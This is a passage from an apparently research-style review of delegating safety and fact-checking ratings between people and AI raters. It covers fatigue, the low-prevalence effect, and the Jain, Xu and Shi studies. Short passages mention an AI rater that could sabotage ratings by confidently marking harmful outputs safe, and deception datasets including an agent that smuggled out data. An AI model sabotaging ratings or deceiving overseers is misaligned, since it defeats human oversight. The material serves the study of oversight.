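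According to the same post, scoring a long response against complex criteria without help is slow, and people may disengage. They also refine their criteria as they go, which Shankar and colleagues called *criteria drift* in 2024, so a person's fiftieth score may not reflect the same standard as their first. In the post's preferred approach, experts list the information that a good response must contain, and an AI searches the responses for it. People then have less to read, but every judgement depends on the AI's matching, so the approach lacks the independent second opinion that hybridisation needs.

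The broadest evidence on people working with AI is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, it found that human–AI teams often did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, and that people found it harder to add value when the AI was more accurate than they were. In most of the studies it covers, a person made the decision after receiving AI advice, so the meta-analysis is evidence against assuming that rater assistance will help, but it does not directly test hybridisation.

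### Fatigue and lapses when people rate everything

Combining requires people to rate every example, but with Jain and colleagues' AI rater, about two-thirds of one typical person's ratings could not change the merged label. A careless rating on one of those examples does no harm in itself, but the effort of rating them may leave people less careful on the remaining third.

How much this matters depends on how long each person works. Jain and colleagues spread their ratings over 475 people, who each worked for one or two hours and rated an average of 42 sentences. If ten trained specialists gave every sentence five ratings between them, each would need about 38 hours. A large crowd keeps sessions short, but safety work that requires rare expertise or access to confidential material can't use so many people.

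There is little direct evidence on fatigue. Psychologists' studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watch for occasional signals, suggest that observers miss signals more often when they are rare. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those experiments used signals that appeared only briefly. A medical image, like an AI output, stays on the screen until the viewer moves on, so a moment's inattention matters less. Fügener and colleagues' sessions lasted about an hour and Hemmer and colleagues' about ten minutes, too short to show what happens over a working week.

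Carelessness from the start may be a bigger problem than tiredness. Fügener and colleagues ran the condition in which people may delegate on three separate groups, with the same task and the same 100 photographs. Accuracy was 74.0% in the first group and 74.8% in the second, but 53.4% in the third, which was run in February 2021. A quarter of the third group scored about 37% or less, and the lowest score was 7%, below the 10% expected from guessing. The researchers link the drop to a wider decline in the quality of work on the same recruitment site during the pandemic.

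Suppose a person who is right 75% of the time when attentive guesses between two labels on one example in five. Their accuracy falls to 70%, and each of their ratings should multiply the odds of the label they chose by 2.3 instead of 3. A developer who still assumed 75% accuracy would overturn too many AI labels when pooling. When choosing who rates each example, the developer would set the delegation threshold too high and send people examples on which the AI is 70% to 75% confident, which the AI rates more accurately. Both designs need test examples with known labels mixed in throughout the work, because a qualifying test on the first day can't detect a later drop in accuracy.

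### Missed failures when nearly everything is fine

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues first showed it in experiments where people searched images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that later studies found the effect in trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers watching for hazards, and that it has been hard to reduce.

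When targets are rare, people miss more of them mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, distinguishes *sensitivity* from the *criterion*. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion is how strong the evidence must be before the person reports a target. Earlier research consistently found that rarity raises the criterion and leaves sensitivity mostly unchanged, so people miss more targets but also give fewer false alarms.

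Feedback seems to make people more reluctant to report rare cases by teaching them to expect few of them. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on identifying cancerous blood cells in which both novices and experts became more reluctant to report rare cells only when they received feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead widened the category to include borderline cases. A rater who sees few unsafe responses and never learns the right answers might therefore start to flag harmless ones.

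Majority voting does little to correct the bias, because all raters share it. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The researchers told the students in advance what proportion of the cells were cancerous, but gave them no feedback during the main task. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and the majority vote of seven students missed even more.

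The result occurs because adding voters makes the majority more likely to choose whichever answer each person tends to give, even if that answer is wrong. If each person independently has a 60% chance of missing a cancerous cell, a majority vote of three people misses it 64.8% of the time, and a majority vote of seven misses it 71.0% of the time.

Epping and colleagues then tried to reduce the misses on DiagnosUs, a platform where a crowd labels medical images. Such platforms mix the images that need labels with test images, on which people receive feedback. In all conditions, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. The researchers varied whether 20% or 50% of the test images showed them, and whether people answered yes or no or gave a probability. Using 50% and asking for probabilities both reduced misses. Recalibrating the crowd's average probabilities improved the labels substantially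 further, and image classifiers trained on the corrected labels also did better.

Recalibration can correct a bias that raters share when voting can't, because the bias is predictable. If the test images show that the crowd's odds are typically three times too low, for instance, the developer can triple them. An image that the crowd gave a 30% chance of cancer would then get 56%, whereas a yes-or-no vote would have recorded it as "no".

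Changing people's own habits is harder. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study that tried seven measures, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased the share of targets people found, but they also increased false alarms. That trade-off may be acceptable for safety ratings, since missing a dangerous response is usually worse than checking a harmless one again.

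The effect undermines several of the calculations for combining human and AI raters. Suppose a person catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones in a balanced test. In real use, where unsafe responses are rare, the same person might catch 70% and wrongly flag 2%. Their "safe" label would then multiply the odds that a response is safe by 3.3 (0.98 ÷ 0.30), rather than the 9 implied by the test. Their "unsafe" label would multiply the odds that it is unsafe by 35, again rather than 9. A combining rule built on the test results would therefore give too much weight to "safe" labels and too little to "unsafe" ones. The person's misses would also bias a prediction-powered estimate of the rate of unsafe responses.

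Delegation by confidence can reduce the problem for people who rate only the responses the AI is unsure about. For example, if 200 of 10,000 responses are unsafe, the AI might be unsure about 500 responses, including 100 of the unsafe ones. Unsafe responses would then make up 20% of what those people see, compared with 2% if they rated everything.

The random audit is affected most, because only 1% of the responses outside the slice are unsafe. If auditors miss 30% of the errors, an audit of 300 kept examples that finds none puts the true error rate below about 1.4%, not 1%. AISI expects the same difficulty in monitoring, where an auditor may face a stream that is nearly all fine, and lists ways to counter it among its research aims. Epping and colleagues' results suggest countering it by planting known failures among the audited examples, telling auditors afterwards which ones they missed,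 and leaving the planted examples out of the estimate.

### The strain of rating only hard examples

Removing the easy examples saves less time than their number suggests. In an appendix, Bondi and colleagues estimate that deferral would cut a month's checking of wildlife photographs from 302 hours to about 3. They allow up to 10 seconds for a hard photograph and 1 second for an easy one, but they calculate the 302 hours using 10 seconds for all 109,000 photographs. With 1 second for the easy ones, checking everything would take about 33 hours, and deferral would save about 90% of the time rather than 99%. Similarly, a developer who delegates the easy examples and uses the average time per example to budget for the rest will set aside too little rater time, because the remaining examples take longer than average.

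Raters may also find a hard queue less pleasant to work on. Fügener and colleagues suggest that people might instead enjoy challenging images more than routine ones, but they did not test this. Hemmer and colleagues did measure higher satisfaction, but their queue was unusually easy for people. If a confidence threshold gives raters examples they get right only 60% or 70% of the time, they will often be unsure, and those paid per right answer will earn less for more work. A developer could pay by the hour, or mix in some easier examples, which would also provide the random audit.

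Some managers might accept lower accuracy to spare people unpleasant work. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to assign imaginary projects to a human or an AI worker. Participants knew the expected accuracy of each worker and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their other work. In the first experiment, with 200 people, it took about 35 points of enjoyment, on a scale that ran to 100, to outweigh 10 points of accuracy. These participants gave more weight to sparing someone a task they would dislike than to giving them one they would enjoy. The other 600 people also knew the stakes. For them, it took 30 points of enjoyment to outweigh 10 points of accuracy when stakes were low, and 61 when stakes were high.

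People had a 10.8-point advantage over the AI on Jain and colleagues' low-confidence slice. At the first experiment's exchange rate, a manager would consider that advantage cancelled if raters enjoyed the queue about 37 points less than their other work. In high-stakes work, the difference in enjoyment would have to be about 66 points. Participants were making quick, hypothetical choices about someone else's job, so the results show that people care whether raters enjoy their work, but don't measure how less enjoyable work affects the raters themselves.

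### Costs by design

The table gives the human effort needed to collect one human label per example for a set of 1,000 examples. Cells marked "AI raters" are based on experiments in which an AI rated AI outputs, and cells marked "other tasks" are based on experiments with images or similar material. Cells marked "design" follow from how the method works. Only the low-confidence slice has AI-rating measurements of both the number of labels and their difficulty.

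| Design | Labels from people | Difficulty for people | Must they judge the AI? | Must they judge themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining | 1,000 (design) | Natural mix, with rare failures easily missed (other tasks) | No (design) | Optional; stated confidence helps a little (other tasks) |
| Delegation by the AI's confidence | 146 (AI raters) | Harder than average: 71.3% right, against 80.6% overall (AI raters) | No (design) | No (design) |
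| Delegation by predicted accuracy of both | About 170 (other tasks) | Easier than average: 84.5% right, against 67.1% (other tasks) | No (design) | No (design) |
| Delegation by the person | About 870, after looking at all 1,000 (other tasks) | Many hard examples stay with the person (other tasks) | Yes, and opinions change slowly (other tasks) | Yes, and people do it badly on hard examples (other tasks) |
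| Rater assistance | 1,000 (design) | Natural mix, with help | Yes, and wrong AI labels mislead people (AI raters and other tasks) | Yes; people follow the AI more when unsure (other tasks) |

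## A controlled study of delegation in fact-checking

In a study published in October 2025, Jain and colleagues had people and an AI rater check text written by a chatbot, whereas the delegation experiments by Fügener, Hemmer, Bondi and their colleagues all used photographs. Jain's team collected human ratings in several waves, with and without AI assistance, so the results also show how much the gain from delegation depends on the raters.

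### The sentences and the raters

The 1,918 sentences came from real conversations with Google's Gemini chatbot, then called Bard, in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers supplied three reference labels per sentence, and the team dropped any sentence that at least one of them thought contained nothing to check. Dropping these sentences made the reference labels more trustworthy, but it also removed borderline cases, such as sentences that mix fact and opinion, which a working system would have to handle.

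The team made the AI rater by fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Pro, which means training it further on examples of the task. People wrote the examples by following the same steps the rater would later use, from splitting the sentence into claims to giving a verdict. A program checked each example as its writer worked, and rejected it if an explanation cited no evidence or a quote did not match the source word for word. The rater's confidence in a label was the share of its usable runs, out of 50 attempted, that agreed with that label.

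The team recruited human raters from Prolific, a site for paid studies, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. The raters completed a short tutorial, had to answer every question in a quiz correctly, and spent the rest of the hour rating sentences using ordinary web searches. They could rate a sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, and the team treated the last three as "inaccurate". The team counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. This slightly penalised people for admitting doubt, because the AI rater always picked "accurate" or "inaccurate".

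### Delegation without assistance

In the first wave, people rated all the sentences without AI help. The team then tried different confidence thresholds and chose 0.62, one of a few values that gave the highest accuracy.

| Source of the labels | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 at or below 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% | |
| Majority of the people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI rater | 87.7% | 60.5% |
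| Delegation | 89.3% | 71.3% |

Humans outscored the AI by 10.8 points (p = 0.006) on the low-confidence sentences, which were 14.6% of the total. This advantage accounts for the overall gain of 1.6 points (p = 0.012), or about 30 labels.

The comparisons here use the human majority's accuracy in this wave from the paper's main text, 80.6%, but an appendix gives it as 84.7%. The AI rater was more accurate than the human majority on either figure. The 89.3% is unaffected because it depends only on how people did on the 280 sentences.

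Jain and colleagues give two reasons why delegation worked. The AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on sentences that were hard for the AI. The published figures imply that the AI was right on about 92% of the 1,638 sentences outside the slice, and the human majority on about 82%. The AI's accuracy was therefore about 32 points lower on the slice, compared with a drop of only about 11 points for the human majority.

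Even perfect human labels on the slice would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%, because the AI's remaining errors were in sentences outside the slice. The first-wave raters achieved just over a quarter of that possible gain.

### How many hours delegation saves

Raters in the first wave rated about 25 sentences an hour, and each sentence received an average of 5.5 ratings. At those rates, rating the whole set would take about 420 hours, and rating only the slice would take about 61, or 85% less.

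But people worked more slowly on harder sentences. In later waves, those who received only sentences with an AI confidence of 0.75 or lower rated about 14 or 15 an hour. At that speed, the slice takes about 106 hours, the saving is 75%, and each extra correct label takes about three and a half hours of human work instead of two. Some of the slowdown may have come from the AI material that most of these raters also had to read, so the saving for unaided raters is probably between the two estimates.

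These hours cover only the rating, and a developer would pay for more time than that. The team recruited raters for 800 hours in the first wave, nearly twice as long as the ratings should have taken. The tutorial and quiz probably account for part of the difference.

### Ten ways of showing the AI's work

Delegation leaves people with the sentences on which the AI is least reliable. The team wanted to know whether the AI's material could still help people rate those sentences, even though the AI was less accurate than the people were.

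In one of the paper's examples, the assistant checks a sentence that calls strawberries a good source of vitamin C. Its search results are its queries and the snippets they returned. Its evidence is a short list of quotes, such as one giving 58.8 mg of vitamin C per 100 g of strawberries and another giving an adult's daily need as 40 mg. Its reasoning explains, claim by claim, what the quotes imply. Its verdict is "accurate", and its confidence is "high (95%)".

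The team recruited ten separate groups to rate the 611 sentences with a confidence of 0.75 or lower. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw one of the following:

- search results alone
- search results and quoted evidence
- search results, evidence and reasoning, in four versions with or without the verdict and with or without the confidence
- the verdict alone, or the verdict and confidence
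- a "debate" between two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

All the assisted raters also saw warnings that the material could be misleading.

On the 280 sentences in the low-confidence slice, only search results with quoted evidence made people significantly more accurate than the unaided group. The table shows how individual raters in three of the groups did when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong. The 45% is an estimate from the other published figures.

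| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

People who saw the reasoning and verdict gained about 15 points where the AI was right and lost about 16 where it was wrong. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so most of the benefit disappeared. These people's labels matched the AI's verdict about 74% of the time, compared with about 58% for unaided raters. The warnings did not prevent this over-reliance.

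The way the team chose what to display may have made the problem worse. Suppose 19 of the AI's 33 usable runs on a sentence end in "accurate" and 14 in "inaccurate". Raters would see whichever of the 19 a separate scoring model rated highest. They would therefore read the best available case for a verdict that only a small majority of the runs supported. Showing evidence without a verdict leaves raters more room to disagree with the AI, since accurate quotes can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them.

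Over-reliance was statistically significant in the groups that saw the verdict with reasoning, with confidence, or with both, but not in the group that saw the verdict alone. This is weak evidence that showing only the verdict is safe, because the harm from showing the verdict with confidence was barely significant, and at least one group without a significant effect had an effect almost as large.

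People shown only search results were 68.7% accurate, close to the unaided group's 67.3%. Those shown a debate were 64.9% accurate, the only group to score below the unaided group, though the difference was not significant. The debate did not seem to help people when the AI's verdict was right or mislead them when it was wrong, so they may have ignored it. It contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and the team had not trained the model to argue both sides, so these results are weak evidence of how a well-designed debate would perform.

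The benefit of quoted evidence is also less certain than its p-value of 0.023 suggests, because the team made nine comparisons with the unaided group. If none of the displays had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one result that strong. Quoted evidence was significantly better than only two of the other displays, debate and the verdict shown with confidence.

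### Bonuses and time per rating

To test whether rewarding accuracy would reduce over-reliance, the team repeated three of the conditions with a bonus equal to an hour's pay. Raters earned it by completing at least six ratings and getting at least 80% of them right.

| What raters saw | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 72.4% |
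| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 67.1% |

None of these differences was significant. However, the bonus did raise unaided people's accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = 0.049). Human labels are most useful to a delegation system on those sentences, so the result deserves a larger test. The bonus did not stop people from following a wrong verdict when they could see one. It also reduced the advantage of quoted evidence over working unaided to 3.5 points, which was no longer significant.

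The design of the bonus may have limited its effect. Someone who is right 67% of the time has about a 36% chance of reaching the target with six ratings, but about 11% with 14, so the bonus rewarded people for rating few sentences. Raters did slow down when offered a bonus, by about the same amount in each condition.

Every form of assistance also made people take longer per sentence than they did unaided. Search results alone took the longest, perhaps because people with nothing else to go on read them closely. Quoted evidence also added a lot of time, possibly because people followed the links. Showing the AI's confidence seemed to add more. A developer who provides evidence therefore pays for slower ratings in the hope that they will be better, and should compare that with spending the same money on extra unaided ratings.

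### Testing the 91.3% figure

The highest accuracy in the study, 91.3%, came from delegating the low-confidence sentences to people who saw quoted evidence. The ten-group experiment had produced too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so the team ran another wave with the evidence display, open to all previous participants, and collected an average of 6.4 ratings per sentence. On the low-confidence sentences, individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time.

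Jain and colleagues compare this 91.3% with the 89.3% from unaided raters and report a significant difference (p = 0.001). But the unaided ratings came from the first wave, and the two groups differed in more than assistance. Many raters in the later group had probably practised the task, and that group cast more votes on each sentence.

A later wave allows a fairer comparison. The team again opened it to the whole pool, had people rate all 1,918 sentences, and compared one unaided group with three assisted ones. They limited every group to the same average number of ratings per sentence. The table shows accuracy after delegation at the 0.62 threshold, using majority votes.

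| Wave | What raters saw | Ratings per sentence | Accuracy after delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing from the AI | About 5.5 | 89.3% |
| Extra evidence wave | Search results and evidence | 6.4 | 91.3% |
| Final | Nothing from the AI | 3.6 | 90.3% |
| Final | Search results and evidence | 3.6 | 90.5% |
| Final | The above with reasoning and verdict | 3.6 | 89.3% |
| Final | The above with reasoning, verdict and confidence | 3.6 | 88.9% |

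Unaided raters in the final wave achieved half of the two-point improvement with fewer votes than the first-wave raters. Adding quoted evidence raised accuracy by only another 0.2 points, or about four sentences. The remaining 0.8 points are the difference between two groups that both saw evidence, so they probably come mainly from the larger number of votes in the extra wave. The study didn't include the fairest comparison for the 91.3%, an unaided group of equally experienced people with six ratings per sentence.

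A delegation system could therefore achieve 91.3% with experienced raters, several votes and quoted evidence together, but this result doesn't show that the quoted evidence was responsible. The paper's appendix reports that assistance brought no further gain in the final wave, and the team suggests that help designed for beginners may not suit skilled raters.

Showing these skilled raters the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. On the slice, unaided individuals were right 74.1% of the time, while those who saw the full output were right 70.0% of the time, a significant difference.

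### What experience was worth

The accuracy of unaided individuals on the whole set rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the final one. On the slice, it rose from 67.3% in the ten-group experiment to 74.1%, a slightly larger gain than less experienced people had made with quoted evidence.

Practice probably explains much of this, since many of the raters had worked on earlier waves or on other teams' fact-checking tasks. But people chose whether to return, and those who were good at the task may have been more likely to. The study can't separate the effect of practice from this selection. A developer could benefit from either, by keeping the same raters for longer or by inviting back the most accurate ones.

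Delegation also took much less work once raters had experience. With just one rating from the final wave's unaided group on each delegated sentence, accuracy was 89.7%, slightly higher than the 89.3% from a majority of more than five first-wave raters. At 14 or 15 sentences an hour, the single ratings would take about 19 hours, compared with about 106 hours for the majority votes. Each extra right label would take about half an hour of work, one-seventh of the earlier figure, not counting the time people spent gaining experience.

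### Combining delegation with different kinds of assistance

Even with assistance, the human raters outperformed the AI only on the sentences where it was unsure, not on the whole set. The team therefore benefited from assistance only when it also used delegation.

The team also considered varying the display with the AI's confidence. For example, raters would see only the evidence when the AI was very unsure and the full output with its verdict when it was moderately confident, and examples where it was highly confident would get no human rating. This did no better than using one kind of assistance throughout.

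The table of results by display suggests why. If people kept responding to the AI's material at the rates shown there, showing the reasoning and verdict would produce more accurate ratings than showing evidence alone once the AI was right on more than about 74% of the sentences. Above about 76%, using the AI's label with no human rating would be more accurate still. Having a person read the AI's verdict therefore makes sense only in this very narrow range. A better display might widen the range if it helped people catch more of the AI's mistakes.

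### Limits of the study

The team chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they reported its accuracy, so the 1.6-point gain is probably slightly too high. Their significance tests don't account for this. In the final wave, which had new human ratings, the best thresholds still lay between 0.62 and 0.72. But that wave reused the same sentences and AI labels, so the study never tested the threshold on new sentences.

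Possible errors in the reference labels are a more difficult problem. The team reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate, but sentences that confuse both an AI rater and the crowd are likely to be hard for trained fact-checkers too. The whole gain depends on 280 such sentences, so a modest number of wrong labels among them could noticeably raise or lower it.

The study also covers only one task, with two possible labels. The chatbot responses date from 2023 and 2024, and a newer chatbot would make different mistakes. The AI rater, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is also old. A newer rater might be right on, say, 71% of the same 280 sentences. The first-wave majority would then add almost nothing, but the final wave's unaided majority, which was right on about 78% of them, would still add about one point. But a newer rater would be unsure about different sentences, and a developer would have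 to measure human accuracy on those. Xu and colleagues, who used a newer AI model and eight datasets, found a gain of only 0.4 points over AI alone.

### Complementarity as a moving target

Jain and colleagues call complementarity "a moving target" because people's advantage over an AI rater changes as models improve. They conclude that researchers need methods they can repeat on each new model to find where people do better. Their raters also improved enough to change which assistance was useful, so developers should repeat the measurements when the people change as well as when the AI does.

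They expect people to remain useful even if AI raters become more accurate on average. AI ability is uneven, so a generally strong rater may still fail on some kinds of examples, and an AI system that has learned to exploit an AI rater's weaknesses may not be able to fool a person in the same way. They also argue that developers shouldn't fully trust AI raters that might one day sabotage the rating process.

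Concern about sabotage is a reason to keep people involved and to avoid choosing what they rate by the AI's confidence alone. A sabotaging AI rater could label a harmful output "safe" with high confidence, and a confidence threshold would then keep that output from human raters. Random audits would give people some chance of seeing it.

Measuring the human contribution will also become harder. When people and an AI disagree, researchers need reference labels more accurate than either to tell who is right. Once an AI rater is as accurate as the trained fact-checkers who produce those labels, a disagreement with the reference label may be the fact-checkers' mistake, and a comparison like this one would no longer show which rater to trust. Jain and colleagues expect that researchers will then need new ways to produce reference labels, and note that there may already be no good way for some subjects,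 such as moral reasoning.

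## Comparisons on examples that both humans and AI have labelled

Jain and colleagues tested one task with one AI rater. To test delegation on many tasks, researchers can have people and an AI label every example separately, then *replay* different delegation rules on the stored labels. For each example, they find the label a rule would have chosen and compare it with the reference label. They can test every rule on the same examples without collecting new human ratings.

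A replay assumes that people would give the same answer to an example whatever else they were rating. The experiments with photographs and medical images give reason to doubt this. A replay also can't measure how people's accuracy would change, or how long they would take, if they rated only the delegated examples.

Small flaws in the data can also reverse a result. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found that on one dataset the unassisted majority votes drew on about seven answers per question, while the assisted groups' votes drew on about three. The extra answers alone made the unassisted votes more accurate, enough to reverse the apparent effect of assistance. On another dataset, the program that read people's answers had discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of their format, but almost none from one of the assisted groups.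 The team corrected both problems before publishing.

### Early work on merging labels

The first such studies with language models reused existing crowdsourcing datasets, which already had several human labels per example. *A Comparative Study on Annotation Quality of Crowdsourcing and LLM* (2024) added labels from language models to these datasets. When the models were good, the merged labels were more accurate than either the crowd's labels or the models' own. This fits the theory of weighted votes. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also studied GPT-4 and crowd workers.

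Li (2024), in *Human-LLM Hybrid Text Answer Aggregation for Crowd Annotations*, studied written answers, which are hard to count as votes because two people rarely use the same words. In Li's method, a language model can combine several people's answers into one, and Li reports that this works well on public datasets. But an AI that reads the human answers before choosing a label is no longer an independent rater, so the method loses some of the protection that separate ratings provide.

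### Nine datasets and GPT-5-mini

Xu and colleagues tested whether the gain from delegation in fact-checking extends to other tasks. They collected answers from 420 lay participants to 1,886 questions from nine datasets, and used up to three people's answers per question. Participants could search the web and use AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. Some of the human answers may therefore contain an AI's mistakes, which would make people look less useful as a second opinion than they are.

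The team dropped one dataset of short factual questions because GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of them correctly. They tested the rules on 952 of the remaining questions. One rule sets a single threshold on the AI's confidence, and another adds a second threshold on the people's confidence. A third, *threshold and comparison*, uses the people's answer only when the AI's confidence is below a threshold and no higher than the people's confidence.

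| Source of the answers | Right answers out of 952 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People (majority) | 475 | 49.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 656 | 68.9% |
| One threshold | 659 | 69.2% |
| Two thresholds | 660 | 69.3% |
| Threshold and comparison | 660 | 69.3% |
| Perfect choice of rater | 741 | 77.8% |

The best rules got four more answers right than the AI alone, three on FACTS Search and one on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The GPQA Diamond gain is doubtful because the right option was always listed first. People chose the first option 38.2% of the time there, compared with 20.9% on other multiple-choice questions.

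The study was too small to measure such a slight gain. Before starting, Xu and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,500 examples to detect an effect as large as the one in the DeepMind study. They tested on fewer, and the effect was only a quarter as large. They estimate that a study like theirs would detect a true gain of 0.4 points just 5.4% of the time, hardly more often than the 5% of the time it would report a difference if there were none. The result is compatible with no gain or with a gain of about one point.

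### Why the rules missed most of the human advantage

People were right and the AI wrong on 85 of the 952 examples (8.9%), but the rules sent only nine of these to people. Since the net gain was four correct answers, the rules must also have replaced about five correct AI answers with wrong human ones. The AI's average confidence in each group of examples may explain these results.

| Who was right | Examples | AI's average confidence |
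|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 0.81 |
| Only the AI | 266 | 0.77 |
| Only the people | 85 | 0.65 |
| Neither | 211 | 0.52 |

The AI was least confident on questions that nobody got right, so if the threshold is low enough to keep the AI's right answers, most of the questions sent to people are ones they can't answer either. Xu and colleagues also tried every possible threshold on the test examples themselves, and the best reached only 69.5%.

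Three datasets about deception made up less than a fifth of the test but supplied a third of the 85 examples. They were SHADE-Arena, Hidden Agenda (in which a chatbot may be steering the user towards a secret goal) and Web of Lies (in which it may be arguing for a false answer). The one-threshold rule gained nothing on any of them, because GPT-5-mini's confidence was at chance level (AUROC of about 0.5).

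The 77.8% ceiling probably exaggerates what better delegation could achieve, because it includes lucky guesses as well as real skill, and no practical rule can predict which guesses will be lucky. GPT-5-mini was wrong on 49 of the 184 deception examples, and people were right on 28 of those. The questions had yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would have been right on about 24 or 25 of the 49.

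There were still signs that people and the AI differed in skill. On FACTS Search, every question that only people got right needed a single lookup, while the AI did better on questions that required chaining several facts. On Hidden Agenda, people noticed social manipulation, such as a chatbot coaxing the user into finding a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats such as suspicious links. Xu and colleagues therefore suggested that the type of question might be a better guide than confidence for deciding who should answer it.

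### People on the AI's least confident examples

Xu's team also examined the tenth of each dataset on which GPT-5-mini was least confident (the fifth for BIG-Bench). On the 122 test questions in this group, individual people were right 28.4% of the time, their majority answer 35.2% and the AI 37.7%. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, people outperformed the AI on examples where its confidence was low.

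The table compares individual unassisted raters in the two studies.

| On the low-confidence slice | Fact-checking (280 sentences) | Eight datasets (122 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People's accuracy | 67.3% | 28.4% |
| People's accuracy where the AI was right | 71.3% | 43.5% |
| People's accuracy where the AI was wrong | 61.5% | 19.3% |

The largest difference is in the last row. This is partly because of the format. With only two labels, a person who disagrees with a wrong AI must be right, whereas many of Xu's questions had several options or needed a written answer. The subject also contributes. On the slice's 20 questions from FACTS Search, the task closest to fact-checking, the human majority got nine right and the AI got six. The sample is too small to prove much, but the direction matches the DeepMind result.

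The team tried two kinds of assistance on this slice. In *top-2 assistance*, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where the AI was wrong, though the smaller rise was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

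In *subtask delegation*, the AI split each question into steps, asked people about the steps it was unsure of and assembled the final answer. This helped on FACTS Search, where 11 of the 20 answers were right, but failed on all 17 deception examples. In one, a chatbot posing as a tutor tried to make the user click a malicious link. The AI turned the conversation into ten questions about gardening, none of them about whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously. Neither kind of assistance raised overall accuracy after delegation above the 69.3% that unassisted people achieved.

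### A larger replay on safety tasks

Many of the same researchers worked on the study by Shi and colleagues, published in October 2026. The study covers 3,957 examples from eight datasets, with three human answers per example in each condition. The AI models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The tasks include judging whether a chatbot's message is deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and whether a statement about a culture is true.

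The potential gain from choosing between human and AI raters looked larger than before. The human majority was right on 62.5% of the examples and Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7%, the human majority was right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect choice between the two would have been right on 78.0%. Pairing Sonnet with people also had more potential than pairing it with Gemini. On the test examples, a perfect choice would have been right on 79.1% with people and 74.9% with Gemini.

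Two features of the study may make the opportunity look larger than it would be in ordinary work. The team kept only tasks on which a screening AI model scored below 70%. They also accepted datasets in which up to a tenth of the reference labels might be wrong. When a reference label is wrong, a person who makes the same mistake appears to have corrected the AI. The team found a SHADE-Arena transcript where this may have happened. An AI model had called the agent suspicious, and the agent had smuggled out data, but the reference label marked it as innocent.

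Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pair of raters. For each, they took whichever rule did best on the test examples, which favours the rules. The chosen rules were still 0.3 points less accurate on average than the better of the two raters on that dataset. This is a demanding comparison, because a developer may not know in advance which rater is better. Some rules were slightly more accurate than the AI alone when all the test examples were pooled.

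### What rating every example adds

Shi's results allow a direct comparison of two rules. The first needs human ratings on every example. It compares the agreement among the three people with the agreement among five runs of the AI, and uses the answer from whichever group agrees more. With two possible labels, this is close to averaging the human and AI probabilities, so it works much like combining. The second rule is ordinary delegation, which needs human ratings only on examples where the AI's confidence falls below a threshold.

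| Rule, with Sonnet as the AI | Accuracy on 3,163 test examples | Human ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet alone | 67.0% | 0 |
| Threshold on Sonnet's confidence | 67.8% | About 900 |
| Answer with more agreement | 67.9% | 9,489 |

The threshold rule gained almost as much as the agreement rule with a tenth of the human work. It needed about 40 human ratings for each extra right answer, compared with more than 300 for the agreement rule. But the threshold rule's gain was not statistically significant on its own, while the agreement rule's was.

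The two rules differed on 77 examples. In each, all three people gave the same answer and four of the AI's five runs agreed on a different one. Keeping the AI's answer on those examples lost 21 correct human answers and avoided 14 wrong ones. With Gemini, the threshold was so low that only 54 examples went to people, and the gain was 0.2 points, compared with 0.9 points from comparing agreement.

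This comparison holds the labels fixed but not the budget. A developer with a budget of 900 ratings might do better by allocating them differently, such as by getting a second and third opinion only when the first person disagrees with the AI. The agreement rule also wastes information, since it always adopts one rater's answer instead of combining a two-to-one human vote with divided AI ratings.

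### Choosing by the type of question

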